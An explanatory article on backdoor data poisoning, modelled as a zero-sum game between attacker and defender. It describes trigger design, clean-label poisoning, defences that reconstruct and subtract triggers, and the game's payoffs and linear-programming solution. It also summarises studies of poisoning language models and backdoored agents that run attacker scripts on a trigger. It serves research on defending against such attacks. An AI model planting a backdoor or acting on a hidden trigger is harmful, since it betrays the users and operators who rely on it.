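# Backdoor poisoning as a zero-sum game between attacker and defender

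## Backdoor attacks, and why they can be studied as a game

A backdoor attack sabotages a machine-learning model before it goes into use. The attacker plants a hidden behaviour, the backdoor, which appears only when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves as its owner expects on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The most common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker slips altered examples into the model's training data.

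Most research on backdoor attacks proposes a single attack or a single defence. A smaller body of work studies the two together as a game. The attacker decides, for instance, how much data to poison, the defender decides how strongly to clean incoming data, and each must account for the other's decision.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early demonstration, planted a backdoor in a detector that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a small yellow square onto the copies, relabelled them as speed-limit signs and trained the detector on the originals and copies together. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector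 trained without the altered copies. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but better results on warning signs partly offset this in the average. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In this example the yellow square is the trigger and "speed-limit sign" is the target class, meaning the wrong answer that the attacker wants.

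Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong. An attacker using adversarial examples never touches the training and has to search for an alteration that fools the finished model. A backdoor attacker intervenes earlier and has more freedom, because they can choose a pattern and then use training to teach the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues liken adversarial examples to bugs in models that nobody has sabotaged. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers fix those bugs, since part of a neural network's purpose is to recognise some property of an input and treat it specially.

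Data poisoning can also have the cruder aim of making the model worse overall. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists general data poisoning among the attacks on a model's availability and backdoor poisoning among the attacks on its integrity. The difference matters for detection. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on a jointly trained model, in which poisoning a tenth of the data made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time. Testing that model on held-out examples would have revealed the problem. The same test on the stop-sign detector would have shown a loss of 0.7 percentage points.

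### Labels, ratios and the two measures of success

Gu and colleagues ran a changed-label attack, in which they altered the images and gave them false labels. Its weakness is that a person who looks through the training data will find stop signs labelled as speed limits. For this reason, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, expect changed-label attacks to fail wherever a defender inspects the training set, unless very few labels are false.

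A clean-label attack avoids the problem by altering training inputs while leaving their correct labels in place. To make a detector misclassify stop signs, the attacker would add the yellow square to photographs of speed-limit signs and change nothing else. The model still learns to associate the square with speed-limit signs, so putting a square on a stop sign can later cause the model to classify it as a speed-limit sign.

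The poisoning ratio, α_tr, is the share of the target class's training examples that carry the trigger. If a collection has ten classes of 1,000 images each and a clean-label attacker adds the trigger to 300 images of one class, α_tr is 0.3, although only 3% of the whole collection carries the trigger. Papers differ on which of these two figures they report. Guo and colleagues use "poisoning ratio" for the share of the whole collection and another term for the share within a class, so ratios from different papers are not always directly comparable.

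Two measurements describe how well an attack worked. Clean data accuracy (CDA) is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs from all other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added.

The attacker needs both ASR and CDA to be high. A backdoor with a low ASR seldom works. A low CDA is just as bad, because the owner will test the model before using it, and a backdoor is useless in a model that nobody deploys. In the setting that Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts a model only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a target fixed in advance.

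These two aims can conflict. When Gu and colleagues raised the proportion of backdoored training images in an experiment on handwritten digits, the error on triggered images fell but the error on clean images rose. The attacker therefore has to choose how much of the training data to poison. The defender faces a similar choice, because filtering the inputs aggressively may remove the trigger but also damages clean images.

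### The threat in 2025 and 2026

Backdoor research began with image classifiers, and much of the game-theoretic work still studies them. The recent worry is mostly about language models, which learn from public web text that an attacker can add to. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

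Backdoors can do more harm than making a model produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in small models that they then turned into agents, programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent could download and run a script of the attacker's choosing. The researchers poisoned at most a thousandth of the initial training text. The backdoor survived several later rounds of training on clean data, the models kept their normal abilities, and the attack worked better on larger models than on smaller ones.

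In *Trained to betray*, written for Microsoft's security teams, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let attackers run code on a victim's machine. Data poisoning is also no longer the only practical way to implant a backdoor. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft researchers implanted one by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining the model. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

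### Defences and the attacks that adapt to them

Defences against backdoors tend to stop the known attacks until someone designs a new attack that evades them. Kallas (2025) gives a typical example in the keynote talk *Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence*. A defence called Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a small trigger from the model. Another, STRIP, perturbs each incoming image many times and checks the predictions, which vary for a clean image but stay unusually stable for a triggered one. Two later kinds of attack evaded both defences. WaNet slightly warps the whole image instead of adding a patch, and other attacks compute a different trigger for every image.

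Researchers often test a new defence against old attacks, which makes it look stronger than it is. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defence papers published since 2018. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and the newest of the five attacks most often used for testing dated from 2021. In the reviewers' own experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, two of the defences cut the ASR of simple added triggers to 1% or less, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against a stealthier clean-label trigger, the defences that suppressed the backdoor best reduced clean accuracy to single digits, too low for the model to be useful. Fewer than half of the papers reported clean accuracy, so readers often cannot tell how much of it a defence lost in achieving a low ASR.

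Public test collections are part of the problem. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that they hardly change after release, so a defence tuned to the triggers they contain can look robust but fail against others.

The usual remedy is an adaptive test, in which researchers attack their own defence as someone who had read their paper would. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) includes such a test. Its defence relies on the model learning the trigger early in training, so the adaptive attacker designs poisoned examples that the model learns slowly. This is a much harder test than a five-year-old attack, but it stops after the attacker's reply. The defender's settings stay fixed, although a defender who expected that reply might have chosen different ones, and the attacker might then have replied differently again.

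Working through such replies one by one may never end. Game theory offers a way to look directly for the best setting against an opponent who also chooses well.

### The vocabulary of games

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The decision-makers are the players. A strategy is a choice a player can make, and a payoff is a number that measures how well a player does under a given combination of strategies.

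In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, heads up or tails up, without seeing the other's. The first player wins a penny from the second if the coins match, and loses a penny to the second if they differ. This is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is always the other's loss, so their payoffs add up to zero.

Either player can be exploited if they are predictable. If the second player always shows heads, the first will show heads too and win every round. To avoid this, a player can use a mixed strategy, which chooses at random among several options with fixed probabilities. Suppose the second player shows heads with probability q. The first player then earns an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 pennies a round by showing heads, and 1 − 2q by showing tails. The first player can profit from heads if q is above 1/2 and from tails if q is below 1/2. Only at q = 1/2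 do both choices earn zero on average. The same reasoning applies with the players swapped.

When both players choose heads half the time, neither gains by changing strategy alone. Such a pair of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium, or just an equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. Some games have an equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single option. Matching pennies does not, but every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize.

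An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome for either side, but it gives the defender a setting that already accounts for the attacker's best response.

### The question that Kallas and colleagues posed

In *Strategic safeguarding*, Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024) applied this vocabulary to backdoors. They asked whether one can model the attacker and the defender of an image classifier as two players in a game, find the settings they choose at its equilibria, and measure how well each side does there.

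Their attacker runs a clean-label attack and chooses numerical settings, such as how strongly to blend the trigger into an image. Their defender chooses how strongly to subtract an estimate of that trigger from incoming images. Each side chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, as in matching pennies but with many more options. The players share an interest in keeping the model accurate on clean data, but Kallas and colleagues still make the game zero-sum by setting the attacker's payoff to the ASR that remains after cleaning, or to zero if the CDA is too low for the defender to accept the model.

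They hoped that an answer could break the cycle of attack and defence. That seems too much to expect from any one game, because an equilibrium covers only the options that the modeller included. WaNet defeated Neural Cleanse by using a different kind of trigger, rather than a better trigger strength. If an attacker does the same to a defender at equilibrium, the defender's solution no longer applies. The question is well posed for attackers who stay within the listed options, and at least one equilibrium must exist if each side has finitely many options.

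## The settings that each player controls

In Kallas and colleagues' model, the attacker chooses up to three numbers and the defender up to two, depending on the variant of the game. In the experiments, each number comes from a short list of values within the limits below.

| Setting | Player | Meaning | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ_tr | Attacker | Weight of the trigger in poisoned training images | 0.01 | 0.5 |
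| Δ_ts | Attacker | Weight of the trigger in images at test time | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| α_tr | Attacker | Share of the target class's training images that carry the trigger | 0.05 | 1 |
| Δ_def | Defender | Weight with which the defender subtracts the estimated trigger | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| α_def | Defender | Share of inputs that the defender cleans | 0.05 | 1 |

### The trigger patterns

*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) introduced the attack for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard kind of image classifier. It is a clean-label attack, meaning the poisoned images keep their correct labels, and this makes it harder to carry out. In a changed-label attack, only the trigger distinguishes the relabelled images from others of their original class, so the network learns to rely on it. A correctly labelled handwritten 3 with a trigger still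 looks like a 3, so the network can classify it without using the trigger. The clean-label attack therefore has to poison roughly ten times as large a share of the data as a changed-label attack. It also needs a trigger pattern that a network learns easily but a person overlooks.

Kallas and colleagues took two such patterns from the 2019 paper, a ramp and a sinusoid:

ramp: x_t(i, j) = Δ · j / w

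sinusoid: x_t(i, j) = Δ · sin(2πfj / w)

Here x_t(i, j) is the trigger's value at row i and column j, w is the width of the image in pixels, and Δ is the height of the pattern. The ramp brightens evenly from left to right. The sinusoid makes vertical stripes, and f, which is 6 in the 2024 experiments, is the number of waves across the image. (Kallas and colleagues print the second formula with the image's height in place of j. That would give every pixel the same value, so it must be a misprint.)

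Barni and colleagues chose the pattern to suit the images. For handwritten digits, they used a ramp, a gradual change in brightness, because the eye misses it on a dark, nearly uniform background but a network detects it easily. Photographs of traffic signs contain a lot of texture that hides the ramp, so they used the sinusoid for those. Kallas and colleagues tested both patterns on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with the digit 3 as the target class.

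The two papers apply the pattern differently. In 2019 the attacker simply added it to the image. In 2024 the attacker blends it in:

x̃ = (1 − Δ_tr) · x + Δ_tr · x_t

where x is the original image and x̃ the poisoned one. Blending also fades the original. At Δ_tr = 0.3 every pixel loses 30% of its own brightness, even where the trigger is zero, and the model may learn to associate this fading with the target class along with the stripes or the ramp.

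### Why training and test strength can differ

At test time the attacker blends in the same trigger with weight Δ_ts, which can differ from Δ_tr. Somebody may look through the training set before training begins, so the attacker has a reason to keep the trigger faint there. At test time the system has to answer at once. Kallas and colleagues reason that nobody can look at every image on an online platform, so the attacker is free to use a stronger trigger. The argument would be weaker for a border gate with a guard beside the camera.

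Barni and colleagues had already proposed using a faint trigger in training and a stronger one at test time, having found that the stronger trigger worked better on the same trained network. The 2024 game also allows the test trigger to be weaker than the training trigger.

### How the defender cleans an image

The defence reverses the blending. If the defender knew the trigger and its strength, they could solve the blending formula for x. Kallas and colleagues use this solution with the defender's own strength, Δ_def, and an estimated trigger, x̂_t:

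x_cl = (x_in − Δ_def · x̂_t) / (1 − Δ_def)

where x_in is the incoming image and x_cl the cleaned one.

For example, a pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) might have x = 0.8, x_t = 0.2 and Δ_tr = 0.3. The poisoned pixel is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If an image with the same blend arrives at test time and the defender has the exact trigger, cleaning at strength 0.3 gives (0.62 − 0.06) / 0.7 = 0.8, the original value. Cleaning at 0.1 gives about 0.67, so part of the trigger's effect remains. Cleaning at 0.5 gives 1.04, slightly above the maximum of 1.

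The right cleaning strength for an image without a trigger is zero, but the defender cannot tell which images carry a trigger and therefore cleans all of them. Cleaning with the exact trigger multiplies the distance between a pixel and the trigger by 1 / (1 − Δ_def), so a strength of 0.5 doubles it. For example, if an untouched pixel is 0.8 and the trigger's value at that pixel is 0.2, the distance grows from 0.6 to 1.2, and the cleaned pixel becomes (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 1.4, far outside the valid range. Software can cut the result back to 1 or leave it unchanged, but either way the network receives an image unlike those it was trained on.

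Kallas and colleagues mention that a defender could run a detector first and clean only the suspicious images, but they leave this option out of their model. The closest setting they include is the cleaning coverage, α_def, which lets the defender leave some images uncleaned. The defender chooses these images at random, so images with the trigger go uncleaned as often as images without it.

### What the defender knows about the trigger

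A real defender would not have the exact trigger. Kallas and colleagues assume that the defender has this estimate instead:

x̂_t = α_tr · Δ_tr · x_t + (1 − α_tr · Δ_tr) · noise

The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The formula comes from supposing that the defender averages all training images of the target class. A share α_tr of these images carries the trigger with weight Δ_tr, so the trigger has weight α_tr · Δ_tr in the average. The rest is the average clean image, which Kallas and colleagues replace with random noise.

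At the lowest settings in the grid, α_tr = 0.05 and Δ_tr = 0.01, the true trigger has a weight of 0.0005 in the defender's estimate, which is almost entirely noise. At the highest settings, α_tr = 1 and Δ_tr = 0.5, its weight is 0.5, so even the most blatant attack that the model allows leaves the estimate half noise.

This has large effects on the cleaned images. Against the weakest attack, cleaning at strength 0.5 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1 to every pixel, which is the whole distance from black to white. At strength 0.05 the noise is only about 0.05. Against the strongest attack, with Δ_ts and Δ_def both at 0.5, the formulas give

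x_cl = x + 0.5 · x_t − 0.5 · noise

The original image is back at full weight, but a good deal of the trigger is still there, now with noise on top.

The noise term is hard to justify because the average of several thousand clean 3s is nearly the same blurred 3 each time. A defender with clean digits from another source could subtract that average, leaving a faint copy of the trigger. Averaging requires access to the training set and a correct guess at the target class, so the formula assumes a defender who has both but does not subtract the clean average.

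### The attacker's dilemma

Raising the poisoning ratio or the training strength makes the model learn the trigger more thoroughly, but it also increases the trigger's weight in the defender's estimate. Kallas and colleagues call this a paradox, and in the 2025 keynote Kallas described the attacker as looking for a "sweet spot" between triggers too weak to work and triggers so strong that the defender detects them.

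The defender's estimate depends only on the product of the attacker's two settings, the fraction of the target class that is poisoned and the strength of the trigger. Poisoning 10% of the class at strength 0.5 gives the trigger a weight of 0.05, and so does poisoning 50% at strength 0.1. The model may not learn the trigger equally well from a few heavily marked images and from many faintly marked ones, so the attacker can look for the combination that the model learns best from at a given weight.

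The estimate does not depend on the test strength Δ_ts, so a stronger trigger at test time gives the defender no extra information. This is a further reason for the attacker to keep Δ_tr low and Δ_ts high.

Kallas and colleagues introduce Δ_tr to balance the trigger's influence against the risk that somebody sees it, but their formulas don't include a person inspecting the training set. Such a person could hardly miss the trigger at Δ_tr = 0.5, where it makes up half of every poisoned image. Apart from any loss of clean accuracy, a strong training trigger therefore hurts the attacker only by improving the defender's estimate, so it matters a lot whether the formula for that estimate is realistic.

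### How real trigger reconstruction compares

Kallas and colleagues set the quality of the estimate with a formula instead of running a detector. They note that defenders have reconstructed triggers in earlier work, but most of those methods search the finished model rather than average training images. For each class, the defender looks for one small change that makes the model assign many different images to that class. If such a change is unusually easy to find for one class, the model probably contains a backdoor, and the defender uses the change as the reconstructed trigger.

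*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) tests a method of this kind on the same sinusoidal attack. Its defender needs the model's internal weights and ten clean images per class. Across eleven combinations of network and image dataset, the reconstructed triggers sent between 85.5% and 99.6% of test images to the target class. The defender in *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) does not need the weights and only runs the model on a small set of clean images, but must specify in advance which general types of trigger to search for, such as patches, blends or warps.

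The most informative comparison is with *REStore* (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024), written by three of the four people behind the game. Its defender sees only the model's outputs, reconstructs a trigger from them and removes it from incoming images. Kallas and colleagues describe the cleaning step in their game as similar. In the keynote, Kallas showed REStore working on a sinusoidal backdoor on MNIST, and reported detection rates above 95%, with under 3% false alarms, at about 50 seconds per model. At that speed, REStore could have examined one model for each of the game's 154 combinations of poisoning ratio and training strength in a little over two hours per trigger pattern, and measured estimates could have replaced the assumed ones.

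Measured estimates would probably have differed from the formula's. A method that searches the model depends on how strongly the model reacts to the trigger, and only indirectly on how much data the attacker poisoned. If poisoning 5% of a class is enough for a reliable backdoor, the defender has a backdoor to find, but the formula gives them almost pure noise. If the model did not learn the backdoor, there is little to find but also little to clean. The formula is right to increase with α_tr · Δ_tr, since more poisoning and a stronger trigger generally help the model learn the backdoor, but nothing in these methods supports a steady increase.

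The type of trigger also matters, and the formula ignores it. Neural Cleanse searches for small triggers, so it does badly when the trigger is faint and covers the whole image. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) ran it on 40 backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using several kinds of trigger. It identified the target class in 4 of them. Their own method, which needs the weights and about 1,000 unlabelled images, identified it in 37. Kallas and colleagues do simulate a defender who subtracts a ramp when the attacker has used a sinusoid, but the formula still determines how noisy the defender's wrong estimate is.

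These methods may also fall short of what the game's defender needs, because a reconstructed trigger can work as well as the original without looking like it. Wang and colleagues explain that patterns close to the real trigger can also activate the backdoor. *Isolate Trigger* (2025), a paper on more exact reconstruction, notes that reconstructed triggers have often looked little like the originals, even when the defender had found the right class. This difference in appearance matters less to a defender who retrains the model. When Jindal and colleagues retrained theirs on correctly labelled images carrying the reconstructed trigger, the average ASR fell from 84% to 6%. Subtraction requires a more accurate estimate, because any difference from the real trigger leaves some of the trigger in place or adds a new error. The REStore results suggest that an approximate trigger can still be good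 enough, at least on simple images.

Jindal and colleagues also found something close to the attacker's dilemma in a real system. They acted as an attacker who knows about the reconstruction method and trains the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that near copies fail. This made the reconstructed triggers about 20% less successful and the attacker's own trigger 30–40% less successful, and the method still detected the backdoors reliably.

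## The payoff, the rejection threshold and how the game is solved

To look for an equilibrium, Kallas and colleagues need a number for every combination of settings that measures how well the attacker does. They calculate it from the attack success rate and the clean data accuracy:

u_A = ASR × 1[CDA > CDA_inf]

u_D = −u_A

Here u_A is the attacker's payoff and u_D the defender's. CDA_inf is the rejection threshold, the accuracy below which the defender refuses to deploy the model. The term 1[CDA > CDA_inf] equals 1 if the accuracy is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.9, an attack with an ASR of 0.3 gives the attacker a payoff of 0.3 if the model's accuracy is 0.95, and 0 if the accuracy is 0.89.

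In the 2025 keynote, Kallas described the payoff as combining clean data accuracy (CDA), attack success rate (ASR) and the threshold, but the formula gives accuracy no separate weight. For a given ASR, a defender whose model is 99% accurate does no better than one whose model is 91% accurate. The formula also leaves out the effort of adding triggers, cleaning images and running the model, which Kallas and colleagues consider minor.

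### Averages over two test sets

Both measures describe the model after the defender has cleaned its inputs. Kallas and colleagues use two versions of the test set, one without the trigger and one with it. They clean both, measure accuracy and attack success on each, and take the averages:

CDA = (CDA_cb + CDA_cp) / 2

ASR = (ASR_cb + ASR_cp) / 2

The subscript cb stands for "cleaned benign" (cleaned images that never had a trigger), and cp stands for "cleaned poisoned" (cleaned images that had one). CDA_cp is the share of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly after cleaning. ASR_cb is the share of trigger-free images that the model assigns to the target class, so it reflects ordinary mistakes and damage from cleaning more than the backdoor.

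Averaging the accuracy can penalize a successful attack. When the trigger makes the model classify a 7 as a 3, the attack succeeds, but the error also lowers CDA_cp. For example, a backdoor might work on every triggered image in a model that is 99% accurate on clean ones. If the triggered test set contains no real 3s, CDA_cp is 0 and the average accuracy is 49.5%. The defender rejects the model, so the attacker's payoff is 0.

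The same arithmetic limits every attack, because a 7 assigned to class 3 is always an error. The ASR can therefore be at most 1 − CDA, and with a threshold of 0.9 the attacker's payoff is always below 0.1. Some of the payoffs that Kallas and colleagues report are slightly higher, probably because their test sets include real 3s, which add to the measured ASR when the model classifies them correctly. Since about a tenth of the test digits are 3s, including them would raise the limit to about 0.2.

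A real defender could not apply this rule, because measuring CDA_cp requires images with the attacker's trigger. Kallas and colleagues introduce the threshold as a minimum accuracy on benign samples, but their results match a threshold on the average of benign and poisoned accuracy. In one case the model is 90.2% accurate on cleaned benign images and 85.8% accurate on cleaned poisoned ones, and the attacker's payoff is zero, although a defender who tested only benign images would have accepted the model.

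### Where the threshold comes from

The rejection threshold comes from the accuracy target in *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues suggest three sources for this target: the user's own knowledge and needs, the accuracy of a simpler model the user trains in-house, and a service agreement with whoever trains the model. Their attacker has no access to the user's held-out data, so it cannot check in advance whether the model will meet the target.

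Kallas and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a task on which an honest model reaches 90% accuracy and the defender accepts 80%. The attack can then lower accuracy by up to 10 percentage points without the model being rejected. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they set the threshold at 0.9 and their honest model is 99.07% accurate, so the permitted drop is about nine points.

They call this choice arbitrary and acknowledge that other researchers usually allow a drop of only 1–2%. They chose the looser limit because it may let them find a wider range of optimal strategies. It is very loose for handwritten digits, because a model can make more than ten times as many errors as the honest one and still pass. A user who compared such a model with a simple one trained in-house, as Gu and colleagues suggest, would probably reject it.

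In *BadNets*, the user tests the model as the trainer delivers it. The 2024 game measures accuracy after cleaning, so the defender can push an otherwise acceptable model below the threshold by cleaning too aggressively.

### The three variants

The payoff formula is the same in all three variants of the game. They differ in who controls which settings.

| Variant | Attacker chooses | Defender chooses | Attacker's options × defender's options |
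|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum control (BG_Min) | Δ_tr, Δ_ts | Δ_def | 196 × 14 |
| Intermediate control (BG_Int) | Δ_tr, Δ_ts, α_tr | Δ_def | 2,156 × 14 |
| Maximum control (BG_Max) | Δ_tr, Δ_ts, α_tr | Δ_def, α_def | 2,156 × 154 |

Each strength can take 14 values, from 0.01 to 0.09 in steps of 0.01 and from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, so an attacker who chooses two strengths has 14 × 14 = 196 options. Kallas and colleagues abbreviate the list of ratios, but their result tables show 11 values: 0.05, and then 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Choosing the poisoning ratio as well therefore multiplies the attacker's options by 11, and choosing the cleaning coverage does the same for the defender.

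In the minimum-control game, neither player chooses the poisoning ratio, and the defender always cleans every image. Kallas and colleagues solve a separate game for each of the 11 ratios. The intermediate-control game combines these 11 games into one and lets the attacker choose the ratio.

Every pair of options needs a payoff, and the largest variant has 332,024 pairs. Kallas and colleagues obtain the payoffs by training a small network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and measuring its CDA and ASR after cleaning. Random differences between training runs can therefore affect the payoffs, and a search for the best options may favour some that did well by luck.

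### "Interval", "static" and "dynamic"

The "Int" in BG_Int is short for "intermediate", not "interval". Kallas and colleagues define every setting in all three variants as a number between 0 and 1, then replace that interval with the short list of values above.

The list leaves out Δ_def = 1, where the definitions fail because the cleaning formula divides by 1 − Δ_def. It also leaves out zero, so both players must take part in the game.

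All three variants are one-shot games, also commonly called static games, because each player chooses only once. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) treats the two terms as synonyms and lists earlier uses of static zero-sum games to model radio jamming, denial-of-service attacks and sabotaged hardware.

Kallas and colleagues describe their game inconsistently. They call it one-shot and its environment static, but elsewhere they call it a dynamic game with continuous feedback between the players. Kallas said in the keynote that both sides adjust their ratios round by round in the maximum-control variant.

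The game in the 2024 paper is mathematically a single-round game. A game over several rounds would need rules for what each player observes after a round and how later payoffs count, which the paper doesn't provide. It leaves strategies that adapt over time to future work. The talk of adaptation makes sense only as an informal picture of how two players might reach an equilibrium, and a small example shows that players who adapt may never reach one.

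### A worked example

Suppose the attacker can choose a bold or a subtle attack, and the defender can clean lightly or heavily. This table shows the attacker's payoffs, using invented numbers.

| | Light cleaning | Heavy cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bold attack | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Subtle attack | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The numbers reflect the attacker's dilemma: heavy cleaning works well only against the bold attack, which gives the trigger away.

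No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one player could always do better by switching. If the players took turns adjusting, the defender would answer the bold attack with heavy cleaning, the attacker would switch to the subtle attack, the defender would go back to light cleaning, and the attacker would return to the bold attack.

The players can do better by randomizing. Let p be the probability that the attacker chooses the bold attack. The attacker's expected payoff is

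0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p against light cleaning,

0.1p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.4p against heavy cleaning.

The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 0.2. The attacker then expects 0.42 whatever the defender does. Without randomizing, the attacker could guarantee at most 0.3, by using the subtle attack.

Let q be the probability of light cleaning. The attacker expects 0.1 + 0.8q from the bold attack and 0.5 − 0.2q from the subtle one. These are equal at q = 0.4, where both are 0.42. A defender who always cleaned heavily could lose 0.5.

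So the attacker can guarantee at least 0.42, and the defender can prevent the attacker from getting more. Neither can gain by changing alone, so the two mixed strategies form an equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0.42.

### The minimax theorem and the linear programme

The two calculations led to the same number even though each considered only one player's worst case. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this happens in every zero-sum game with finitely many options. His minimax theorem states that

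max over p of min over q of U(p, q) = min over q of max over p of U(p, q),

where p and q are now the players' full lists of probabilities and U is the attacker's expected payoff. Daskalakis (2017), in *The Minimax Theorem*, explains the two sides by imagining that one player has to announce their probabilities in advance. The left side is what the attacker gets by announcing first, and the right side is what the attacker gets if the defender announces first. According to the theorem, announcing first costs nothing, as long as the player keeps the actual random draw secret.

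Kallas and colleagues print this equation with single options instead of probabilities. In that form it does not hold for the example above, where the left side would be 0.3 and the right side 0.5. But their results include mixed strategies, so they must have solved the version with probabilities.

With thousands of options, nobody can find the equilibrium by setting two expressions equal. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, sets out the standard method, which is to write each player's problem as a linear programme. A linear programme asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression, subject to conditions that are also linear. If a_ij is the attacker's payoff when the attacker picks option i and the defender picks option j, the attacker has to choose probabilities p_1, …, p_m and a number v so as to

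maximise v

subject to p_1·a_1j + … + p_m·a_mj ≥ v for every defender option j,

where the probabilities add up to 1 and none is negative.

Each condition means that the attacker expects at least v against one of the defender's options. The programme does not need conditions for the defender's mixed strategies, because the payoff against a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs against the single options and so is also at least v. The worked example has two conditions, 0.3 + 0.6p ≥ v and 0.5 − 0.4p ≥ v. The maximum-control game has 154 conditions and 2,156 probabilities, which is still a small problem for a computer.

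The defender's programme is a mirror image, with probabilities q_1, …, q_n and a number w:

minimise w

subject to a_i1·q_1 + … + a_in·q_n ≤ w for every attacker option i.

The two programmes are dual to each other, and a general theorem about dual programmes guarantees that the best v equals the best w. This is a modern proof of the minimax theorem. The connection dates from October 1947, when, according to von Stengel, George Dantzig explained his new idea of linear programming to von Neumann, who replied with a lecture on duality.

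A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but Daskalakis shows that the attacker's payoff is the same in all of them. Any equilibrium strategy of the attacker also forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the defender, so the players do not have to agree on which equilibrium to play. The value that a solver reports is therefore unique, but another solver could return different settings for the same game.

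The attacker also never needs to mix more options than the defender has. In the intermediate-control game, the attacker needs at most 14 of its 2,156 options, so short lists of settings in the solution are to be expected.

### Why the grid matters

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only for finite games, but the definitions by Kallas and colleagues allow every number between 0 and 1, so the players have infinitely many options. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) describes how mathematicians extended the guarantee to some infinite games. Ville did so in 1938 for zero-sum games in which players choose numbers from an interval, and Glicksberg covered a wider class in 1952. Both results require payoffs that change continuously with the players' choices.

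The rejection threshold breaks this condition. If a slightly stronger trigger lowers the accuracy from 0.9001 to 0.9, the attacker's payoff jumps to zero. Suppose that a stronger trigger always raises the ASR and lowers the accuracy, and that the accuracy reaches 0.9 at a strength of 0.3. The attacker then wants the largest strength below 0.3, but there isn't one. A strength of 0.299 is better than 0.29, 0.2999 is better still, and so on.

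In this case the attacker can at least get as close as they like to the best possible payoff. Some discontinuous games have no equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies, not even an approximate one. One example is a zero-sum game that Sion and Wolfe published in 1957, in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. The first player can guarantee an average payoff of no more than 1/3, but the second can't hold the first player's average below 3/7.

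Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players can use a more general kind of probability. Roughly speaking, an attacker could choose "just below 0.3" without giving any single number a positive probability. This is useful in theory, but an attacker can't implement such a choice in a training script.

Kallas and colleagues avoid the problem by using a finite grid. With 14 strengths and 11 ratios, Nash's guarantee of an equilibrium applies however sharply the payoffs jump. But the equilibrium depends on the grid. The grid has no strengths between 0.2 and 0.3, so if the accuracy crossed the threshold at a strength of 0.29, the attacker would have to use 0.2 and miss any extra payoff from 0.28.

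### Rejection costs the defender nothing

The threshold has a more serious effect on the defender's incentives. The attacker's payoff is never negative, so the defender can do no better than zero, which it gets by rejecting the model.

We can see the effect of this by adding a third option to the worked example, cleaning so strong that the model becomes useless whatever the attacker does.

| | Light cleaning | Heavy cleaning | Ruinous cleaning |
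|---|---|---|---|
| Bold attack | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Subtle attack | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Whichever attack is used, ruinous cleaning gives the attacker less than any of the defender's other options, so it is a dominant strategy. The defender always chooses it, and the value of the game falls from 0.42 to 0. The attacker now earns nothing from either attack, so any mixture of the two belongs to an equilibrium. If a solver reports a particular attack, that attack has no special significance.

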